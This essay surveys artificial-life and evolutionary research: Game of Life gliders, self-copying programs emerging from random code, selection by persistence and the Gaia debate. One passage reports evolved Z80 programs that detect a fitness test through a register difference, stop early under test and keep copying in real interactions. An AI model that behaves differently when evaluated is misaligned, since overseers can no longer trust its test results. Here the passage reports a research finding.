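Gliders in the Game of Life also begin, last for a while and end. Beer measured how their numbers change on a 100 × 100 board whose opposite edges join, after turning each cell on at random with probability p. Each of the glider's 16 shapes needs five cells on and 17 off, so the chance that there is already a glider at a given place is

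16 p⁵ (1 − p)¹⁷.

This is highest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23. The board then starts with about 1.2 gliders on average. Almost all of these break up at the first step, and nearly every glider on the board after that step formed from cells that weren't a glider before.

For values of p from 0.2 to 0.6, the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps. Gliders then break up slightly faster than they form, and over several thousand steps the number declines to almost zero. A few gliders remain indefinitely only in two narrow ranges of p, one low and one high. Beer suggests that gliders need a fairly busy board to form and a sparse one to survive, and that these ranges offer a compromise between the two.

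The gliders are born and die at a high rate, and some last longer than others. But a typical glider forms out of debris and has no parent, so one that survives for a thousand steps does not make later gliders more durable. The number of gliders depends instead on the state of the board. Beer mentions a few kinds of surroundings that split one glider into two, whose properties depend in a regular way on those of the original. This is a trace of heredity, but a very limited one because gliders have only 16 shapes.

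### Copying programs from random code

Langton and Sayama designed loops that could copy themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether copying could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and in their main language ten of these are instructions. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. The other values do nothing when run but can serve as data.

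In each round, called an epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the combined string, which may rewrite any part of itself, and then cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. Nothing rewards any particular behaviour. If a program S happens to copy itself over its partner F, the result is

S + F → 2S.

The number of programs never changes, so each new copy overwrites an existing program, which disappears.

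To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate the entropy of the individual bytes and subtract the whole soup's compressed length per byte. In a random soup, the two are about equal, because random bytes don't compress. In a soup full of copies, the bytes may still be varied, but the soup compresses well, so the difference is large. In one run, they also tagged each byte with its place and time of origin and moved the tag whenever a program copied the byte. They used the tags to trace the first copier to a single string at about epoch 2,355.

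Once a copier is established, it spreads fast. If its numbers doubled every epoch, a single program would occupy half of the soup after 16 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that takeover time grows only with the logarithm of the soup's size. On a two-dimensional grid where programs meet only their neighbours, the copiers advance as a wave, and takeover time grows with the width of the grid. Different copiers can then coexist longer and compete for territory.

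The researchers ran each of the following versions 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.024 per cent | 16,000 | About 40 per cent |
| Random, with a fixed schedule of pairings | None | 16,000 | About 50 per cent |
| Random | 0.024 per cent | 128 | 3 runs |
| Random, plus one hand-written copier | 0.024 per cent | 128 | 22 per cent |

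The short runs test whether the random starting soup already contained a copier. Only three ended in a takeover, but a copier can also be lost before it spreads, as most of the hand-written ones were. If chance copiers spread as often as the hand-written ones, about 1.4 per cent of random soups would have contained one, far too few to explain a success rate of 40 per cent. Mutation doesn't explain it either, since copiers arose at least as often without it. That leaves the programs' rewriting of themselves and one another as the main source of copiers.

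Whether copiers arise from random code depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of another language, Forth, a single instruction can copy itself into the partner's string, and almost every soup had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write is 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which 25 bytes are enough. Copiers spread in both SUBLEQ and the variant when the researchers put one in the soup, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the simplest copier largely explains the difference between languages.

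These soups meet Lewontin's conditions once copying begins, and evolution seems to continue. In soups of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, several waves of increasingly capable copiers often replace one another. The evidence for this stage is mostly examples, though, partly because individuals are hard to count. A copier is usually much shorter than 64 bytes, and it may land at a different position in its partner's string, so two strings can contain the same copier without matching. Checking every stretch of bytes would take too much computing. The compression measure shows that something has taken over the soup, but not how many births and deaths occurred.

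### Copying and solving problems together

A copier in these soups only has to copy. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues made it advantageous for programs to do more. They used 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs, divided into 32 niches. Each niche is a grid with its own mathematical task, calculating a formula such as n² + n.

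Before a program can interact with a partner, the computer tests it on three values of n. A program that fails still gets to interact with probability 0.3. For one that passes, the probability is

1 − 0.3 × (average steps used)/512,

so a program that takes 256 steps per answer interacts with probability 0.85. Passing gives a program more chances to interact, but the computer never copies it. A program that solves its task and can't copy itself will sooner or later be lost under one that can.

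Copying and problem-solving arose together in runs of a million epochs. The earliest successful copiers filled the whole program with a long chain of instructions that each moved a couple of bytes. As they spread, they overwrote programs that had begun to solve tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, copiers appeared that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. In a separate test, four bytes were enough for such a copier, leaving 28 bytes of the program for other purposes. The block copiers took over, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

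Cicala and colleagues repeated the runs without tasks, letting every program interact whenever it had a partner. Mutations disrupt the compact copiers less often, so they still took over, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction, another compact method evolved that copies one byte at a time in a loop. It took over consistently in runs with tasks, but the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs in runs without them, so the tasks influenced how the programs reproduced.

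In a minority of runs, some programs came to behave differently in the test and in real interactions. The computer stores the value of n in a particular memory register during the test but sets that register to zero during an interaction. The programs used this difference to stop early in the test, which saved steps, and to keep running when they had a partner to copy themselves into. Nobody had written this behaviour, though the researchers had built in the register difference and the penalty for extra steps.

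Programs solved more of the harder tasks when they didn't have to evolve the ability to copy. In this control version, the computer copied one program over its partner, so programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. When copying had to evolve, solutions reached a given niche from a wider variety of other niches, but that variety didn't make the search more successful.

### What the designers still supplied

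The designers of these soups left much more to the programs than Ray did in Tierra, where he wrote the first creature and the operating system protected its block of memory. They didn't write a copier, and in the 2024 experiments they didn't reward one. But they chose languages with instructions that can copy, and in the Z80 a single instruction can do nearly all the copying. They also fixed the number and length of the strings, so every copy had to replace something, and decided when programs would meet and where to cut the joined string. In 2026, they added the niches and the tests that favour programs with correct answers. Without a few exchanges between niches, the programs solved nothing harder than a linear formula.

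The separate strings are the easiest of these to remove. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran a single string of 65,536 bytes, in which the computer repeatedly starts at a random position and executes the code there. Copiers still arose and spread, although in the main language the researchers had to start the two pointers some distance apart to get copiers that worked in a loop. A copier in this string is any stretch of bytes that gets itself copied. Nothing marks where one program ends and the next begins, so counting births and deaths requires finding each copier's edges first.

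## Can selection act on things that persist but do not reproduce?

If nothing in a world reproduced, things would still begin, last for a while and end. Some would last longer than others, and this alone changes what a collection contains.

Suppose we start with 500 entities of one kind, with a half-life of 10 steps, and 500 of another, with a half-life of 20. After t steps, the numbers we expect to remain are

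500 × 2^(−t/10) and 500 × 2^(−t/20).

After 100 steps, these come to about 0.5 and 16. The longer-lived kind has risen from 50 to 97 per cent of the collection, just as the faster-dividing cells did in Godfrey-Smith's example. But those cells multiplied, whereas here almost everything has vanished and nothing new has appeared.

Selection by survival is a change in a collection that happens only because some members last longer than others. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, borrows an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite contains quartz, feldspar and mica. Weathering turns the feldspar and mica into clay but does little to the quartz, so most beaches consist of the quartz left over from granite.

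New arrivals keep a collection from running out, but they also limit how much its composition can change. If 100 of each kind arrive at every step, the shorter-lived kind settles at about 1,500 and the longer-lived kind at about 2,900, so the longer-lived kind never exceeds about 66 per cent of the total. Toman and Flegr (2017) make the same point in *Stability-based sorting* about a snowstorm, in which fragile flakes never vanish from the snow cover because more keep falling.

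Toman and Flegr apply the idea to anything with a history, including planets, memes and civilisations. They distinguish static stability, which is how unlikely a thing is to expire or turn into something else, from dynamic stability, which is how much faster things of a given kind copy themselves than they are lost. Natural selection favours dynamic stability, so a short-lived organism can do well by breeding fast. Sorting by static stability works more slowly, because whatever lasts doesn't multiply. Toman and Flegr accept that such sorting can't normally build complex adaptations, but argue that it can preserve traits that help their bearers last despite being disadvantageous in the short term. They suggest that this may help explain why sexual reproduction is so widespread.

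### From survivors to reproducers

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks selection among things that don't reproduce is too weak to be interesting, because it can't lead to adaptations. Bourrat largely agrees that it can't, but argues that ordinary natural selection could grow out of it. Bourrat bases this argument on a series of simulations that each start with 5,000 entities. Each entity has its own chance of surviving a step, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. In the versions with reproduction, only one entity can reproduce at the start, and the program removes entities at random whenever the population exceeds about 5,000.

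| Who can have offspring, and what they inherit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The population soon dies out |
| One entity, whose offspring are all sterile | The population dies out after about 700 steps |
| One entity, and at most a fifth of its offspring | The population recovers, but the most durable entities level off at about 5 per cent |
| The same, and offspring also inherit their parent's chance of survival | The most durable entities take over |

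The third version shows that reproduction isn't enough for improvement. A durable parent has more offspring because it lives longer, but each offspring's chance of survival is set at random, so the offspring don't inherit the parent's advantage.

In another simulation, mutations could change how many of an entity's offspring were able to reproduce and how reliably they inherited this ability. After about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5 per cent of the population could reproduce. Bourrat concludes that reliable heredity can be a product of selection instead of a condition for it. This is a good argument about how heredity might improve, but it doesn't show how heredity starts, because Bourrat put the first reproducer into the population by hand.

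### Selection on a single planet

The debate about survival without reproduction is partly about the Gaia hypothesis that life and its environment regulate themselves in a way that keeps the Earth habitable. Richard Dawkins and others objected that natural selection can't have favoured such regulation, because there is only one Earth and it has no offspring.

Doolittle, in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, replies that we can treat all life on Earth as one individual. Life on Earth is a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. Doolittle also wants to count lasting longer, not only reproducing more, as an outcome of natural selection.

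The argument goes further than the half-life example because a clade can change while it lasts. Lenton, Daines and colleagues explain in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that a biosphere that survives has more time to acquire further traits that help it survive. It also has more time to acquire harmful ones. Among many biospheres, those with harmful traits would tend to disappear, and the rest would look increasingly well adapted. A single biosphere would survive only by luck unless something reversed the harmful changes.

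Lenton and colleagues propose such a mechanism, which they call sequential selection. Their model for it is the homeostat, a machine that Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Whenever one of its essential variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until the new wiring kept the variables in range.

The Earth might reach a stable state through a similar search. Suppose a new form of life upsets the climate and the planet almost freezes over. Most life dies, the survivors spread from a few warm refuges, and a different combination of life and environment develops. Combinations that destabilise the environment soon end, while those that stabilise it last until another innovation or an outside shock disrupts them. Lenton and colleagues describe this process as "satisficing rather than optimising", because it stops at the first combination that works and can't refine it.

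### Three games with dice

In *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, Arthur and Nicholson (2024) use dice to work out what each of these mechanisms can do. The number on a die determines how many steps it stays unchanged, so a high number represents a stable biosphere.

For survival alone, we roll a large number of dice once and remove each die when its time is up. If the dice have M faces, the average number on those remaining at step t is

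(M + t)/2, for t up to M.

With ordinary dice, the average rises from 3.5 at the first step to 6 at the sixth, although no die has changed.

For sequential selection, we use one die and roll it again whenever its time is up. Somebody who looks at a random moment should expect to see

(2M + 1)/3,

which is about 4.3 for an ordinary die, even though the average roll is 3.5. This is because a six stays on show six times as long as a one. The thousandth roll is no better than the first.

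The third game adds memory. Each time the die shows its highest number, it gains another face with the next number on it. A die with M faces takes M rolls on average to show its highest number, and an average roll lasts about M/2 steps, so it takes about M²/2 steps to gain a face. Adding up these waits gives a total time of about M³/6, so after t steps the die has about (6t)^(1/3) faces. The number we expect to see is then

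[2 (6t)^(1/3) + 1]/3,

or about 12 after a thousand steps and 121 after a million. Later rolls now really do tend to be higher than earlier ones, though progress keeps slowing because good rolls last so long.

Arthur and Nicholson conclude that the improvement in the first two games comes only from how we sample the dice, and that memory produces a real tendency to improve. The formulas support this, but the third game guarantees an upward trend because its rule adds faces and never removes any. The games do not show whether a planet has this kind of memory.

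Their earlier simulations of ecosystems, in *Selection Principles for Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2019), build in the trend less directly. Species help or harm one another and their shared environment by random amounts. Without mutation, the average population of the surviving ecosystems rose only because those with small populations died out. Replacing each extinct ecosystem with a new random one also made later populations larger, because the replacements continued until one lasted.

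Each of the 1,000 runs with mutation started from a single species. On average, population and diversity grew with the logarithm of time, and upheavals became rarer. The effect of species on their environment stayed favourable but didn't clearly improve. After each upheaval, the next set of dominant species formed from what remained of the old set and from a growing collection of rare species, which served as the memory. Arthur and Nicholson suggest that dormant microbes, refuges from bad climates and the transfer of genes between species serve as memory on Earth.

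This is better evidence than the dice that memory can lead to improvement, but it still involves reproduction. Although the ecosystem has no offspring, its organisms copy their genomes and compete, and Arthur and Nicholson list Darwinian selection among the conditions for the effect.

### Cumulative selection

In November 2026, Arthur, in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposed a general account that covers both ordinary natural selection and cases without reproduction. It describes a system by its features, such as the positions of the wheels in a lock, and by its state, which is the set of values those features have at a given moment. The system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

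- Variation: the values change at random over time.
- Differential persistence: some states last longer than others.
- Memory: the present state lasts about as long as recent states did.

The more durable the state is after a change, the longer the next change takes to come, so the system spends most of its time in durable states. Memory lets it reach them by small improvements instead of one lucky jump.

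Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins, a single lock that has no offspring. The lock has 23 wheels that each show one of 26 letters. If we spin every wheel at each try, we need about 26²³ tries on average to spell a given phrase, which would take about 10²⁵ years at one try per second. If the wheels that show the right letter stay fixed and we spin only the others, we need about 100 tries. If we also have to find the letters in order from left to right, we need 576 tries, or about ten minutes.

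Making many random tries does not make up for failing to keep the right letters. If a trillion planets each made one random try, they could expect to find a phrase only eight letters long. Arthur uses this kind of calculation to argue against the idea that the Earth's regulation is a lucky accident on one planet among many.

The right letters also have to stay in place fairly reliably. Suppose that at every try we spin all the wrong wheels, and also spin each correct wheel with a probability of 1 per cent. The lock then settles at about 18 correct letters on average. At 10 per cent, it settles at between six and seven. Above some rate of loss, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search is no better than guessing.

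In the example, a correct letter stays put only because that is a rule of the game. In a real system, each partial success would have to be more durable than what came before, and Arthur accepts that the paths open to living things are more complicated. A single system also has no spare copies, so a harmful change to the only biosphere could end it, whereas a harmful mutation in one bacterium leaves the others unchanged. Arthur considers adding a condition that no change destroys the system, but leaves it out because the possibility of destruction sometimes matters.

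### Is reproduction just one way of doing it?

Arthur argues that Lewontin's conditions are a special case of these three. The system is now a population, mutation provides the variation, and the resemblance between parents and offspring provides the memory. Differences in fitness are supposed to provide the differences in persistence. If a fraction p of some finches have long beaks, which give them a small advantage s, the time it takes p to rise by a small amount ε is about

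ε/[s p(1 − p)].

The match is imperfect. This time is the same when 1 per cent of the finches have long beaks as when 99 per cent do, and about 25 times as long as when half of them do. By this measure, a population that has hardly begun to adapt is as persistent as one that has almost finished. The birds' fitness explains why the population moves from one state to the other, and the persistence of the population's state doesn't add to that explanation.

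The account is more useful where it is hard to say what reproduces. Pando, a stand of quaking aspen covering about 40 hectares, is a single clone whose trunks grow from one root system. Arthur treats the positions of the trunks as its features. Trunks on good soil last longer, and new trunks appear within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, so the grove can build up where conditions are good. If new trunks could appear anywhere, they would land on good soil only by chance.

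We could also treat each trunk as an individual with offspring. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, examines several attempts to do without reproduction and proposes a revised version of Lewontin's account. Papale sees no need for a new theory to explain Pando, because Lewontin's conditions already apply to clones such as bacteria. Arthur agrees that Pando alone doesn't require giving up the standard theory, but points out that individual plants are notoriously hard to count.

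Holobionts, which are hosts together with the microbes that live in them, are a stronger case. Suppose hosts with more microbes have more offspring, but all the microbes enter a common pool, from which each young host draws its own at random. A host's offspring then resemble it no more than they resemble any other host, so Lewontin's heredity condition fails. The average number of microbes per host still changes only gradually from one generation to the next, which is enough to satisfy Arthur's memory condition. The memory is in the shared pool, so the whole population with its pool adapts, not any one holobiont.

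For clades, the feature is diversity, which changes as new species appear. Clades with many species probably last longer. Arthur considers the memory condition met because a clade remains the same clade however fast it changes. But the condition also requires the clade's durability to change gradually, and a clade that suddenly loses nearly all its species also loses its durability, even though it is still the same clade.

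Arthur includes the training of neural networks, even though the changes aren't purely random. But the conditions exclude the weathering of granite, because the grains don't vary, and a search that starts afresh after every failure, because it has no memory. They also exclude sequential selection if nothing carries over from one reset to the next.

### When lasting parts go into new combinations

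A memory can also consist of parts that stay available long enough to be used. In *How Information Evolves*, Adler (2026) simulates this with a process called stability-driven assembly, which starts with the letters A, B and C. In each generation, the program removes expired strings, adds some new letters and makes 100 new strings from randomly drawn pairs. In the simplest version, it joins the two strings end to end and leaves the originals in the pool.

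Strings have different lifetimes:

| String | Lifetime in generations |
|---|---|
| ABCABA | 100 |
| ABC and ABA | 50 |
| AB and BC | 30 |
| Any other | 1 |

Because AB lasts for 30 generations, the program has many chances to join it to a C and make ABC. A lasting string becomes common, so the program draws it more often and uses it in more new strings.

In the control, every string lasts for one generation, and the entropy of the mixture stays at about 6 bits, as it would if 64 kinds of string were equally common. With unequal lifetimes, the entropy falls to about 4 bits, or 16 equally common kinds. It also fluctuates, because long strings that formed at about the same time expire together. In another version, the program recombines pieces of the two strings instead of joining them whole, and the entropy falls more smoothly, to about 3 bits, or eight equally common kinds.

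Lasting strings clearly came to dominate, but the control doesn't show how much of this happened because they were drawn more often. Things that last become common even if they never contribute to anything new, as the example with steady arrivals showed. To separate the two effects, we would need a control with the same unequal lifetimes in which common strings were no more likely to be drawn than rare ones. Adler also chose the lifetimes so that the steps towards ABCABA were durable.

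In a chemical version, the program uses a rule of thumb to calculate the lifetimes of simulated molecules from their structure. After 1,000 generations, one molecule made up about 54 per cent of the population, and the number of different compounds had fallen from a peak of more than 200 to about 50. Adler wrote the rule for lifetimes but didn't select that molecule in advance, and leaves tests over many runs to future work.

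It is also debatable whether these things fail to reproduce. With simple joining, ABC can form from AB and C when no ABC exists, so it needs no parent of its own kind. With recombination, two copies of one string can produce a third while both originals remain, which is close to reproduction with heredity. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (Adler, 2026) stresses that the fall in entropy doesn't by itself demonstrate open-ended evolution. *Evolutionary features in a minimal physical system* describes a model closer to physics, in which heat makes building blocks attach and detach, and reports selection both with and without reproduction.

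### Does persistence explain adaptation?

The standard objection to this idea is that "what lasts has lasted" is true by definition. Toman and Flegr concede that it sounds like a tautology, but argue that it has nontrivial consequences once entities interact and each one's stability depends on the others.

The principle is empty unless we can measure stability separately from the survival it is meant to explain. In the example, we can work out the two half-lives from the first ten steps and predict that the longer-lived kind will make up 97 per cent of what remains at step 100. That prediction could be wrong, for instance if the longer-lived kind became fragile once its neighbours had gone.

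If this account is right, it explains why most of the remaining entities have the longer half-life. It doesn't explain how any entity came to have that half-life, since 500 had it from the start. For the same reason, Arthur and Nicholson think explaining Gaia by survival alone reduces it to a tautology about observers. Any observers must live on a planet that has stayed habitable, so finding ourselves on one tells us little about how it came to be habitable.

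Natural selection also helps to explain origins, a point Bourrat takes from Godfrey-Smith. When a useful variant becomes common, there are more individuals in which the next useful mutation can occur. But selection by survival makes the better kind more common only as a proportion, while its numbers fall. Suppose each of our longer-lived entities has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of a change that would make it even more durable. With 16 left, the chance that at least one changes in a given step is about 1.6 per cent. If they had multiplied to fill the 1,000 places, it would be about 63 per cent.

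So persistence can help explain adaptation if the system keeps a partial success while other things continue to vary. In Bourrat's simulations, offspring preserve partial success by inheriting their parents' durability, and in Arthur's lock the fixed wheels preserve it. Lasting a long time isn't enough alone, since a grain of quartz does so without becoming more durable.

### What is the individual?

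These accounts need different things to count as individuals, and they disagree about what ends one.

| Account | What we have to follow | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by survival | A separate thing, such as a grain of quartz | Its destruction |
| Toman and Flegr | Anything that can last, material or not | Expiring or turning into something else |
| Doolittle | The clade of all life | The extinction of every descendant |
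| Lenton and colleagues | One arrangement of life and its environment | A collapse that the planet's life survives |
| Arthur | A system, and separately its state | For a state, a change larger than a chosen amount |
| Adler | One instance of a pattern | The end of its lifetime |

Suppose the Earth almost freezes over and life recovers in a different form. Doolittle would say that one individual has survived, while Lenton and colleagues would say that one arrangement has ended and another has begun. Arthur can describe the event either way, depending on which system and features someone chooses and how large a change they count as the end of a state. A similar choice determined how many individuals there were when debris turned a glider back.

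Doolittle (2016) also argues that selection between clades can maintain properties of a whole clade. That requires several clades to compare. Every clade contains smaller ones, so the number of individuals depends on where we divide the tree of life. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, separate the question of what an organism is from that of what can evolve, and argue that the Earth is an organism but not a Darwinian individual. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, criticise parts of Doolittle's programme but think it helps clarify what a fuller theory of Gaia would need.

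According to a project description on the John Templeton Foundation's website, finding a non-arbitrary definition of the things that persist has been "a sticking point". The researchers propose to follow variants of the great chemical cycles, such as the nitrogen cycle, together with the organisms that drive them, and to define each variant by the chemical and climatic conditions that contain it. Different microbes could then take over a cycle without ending it. But each variant also changes the conditions that are supposed to define it, so the researchers would still have to say how much those conditions can change before one variant ends and another begins.
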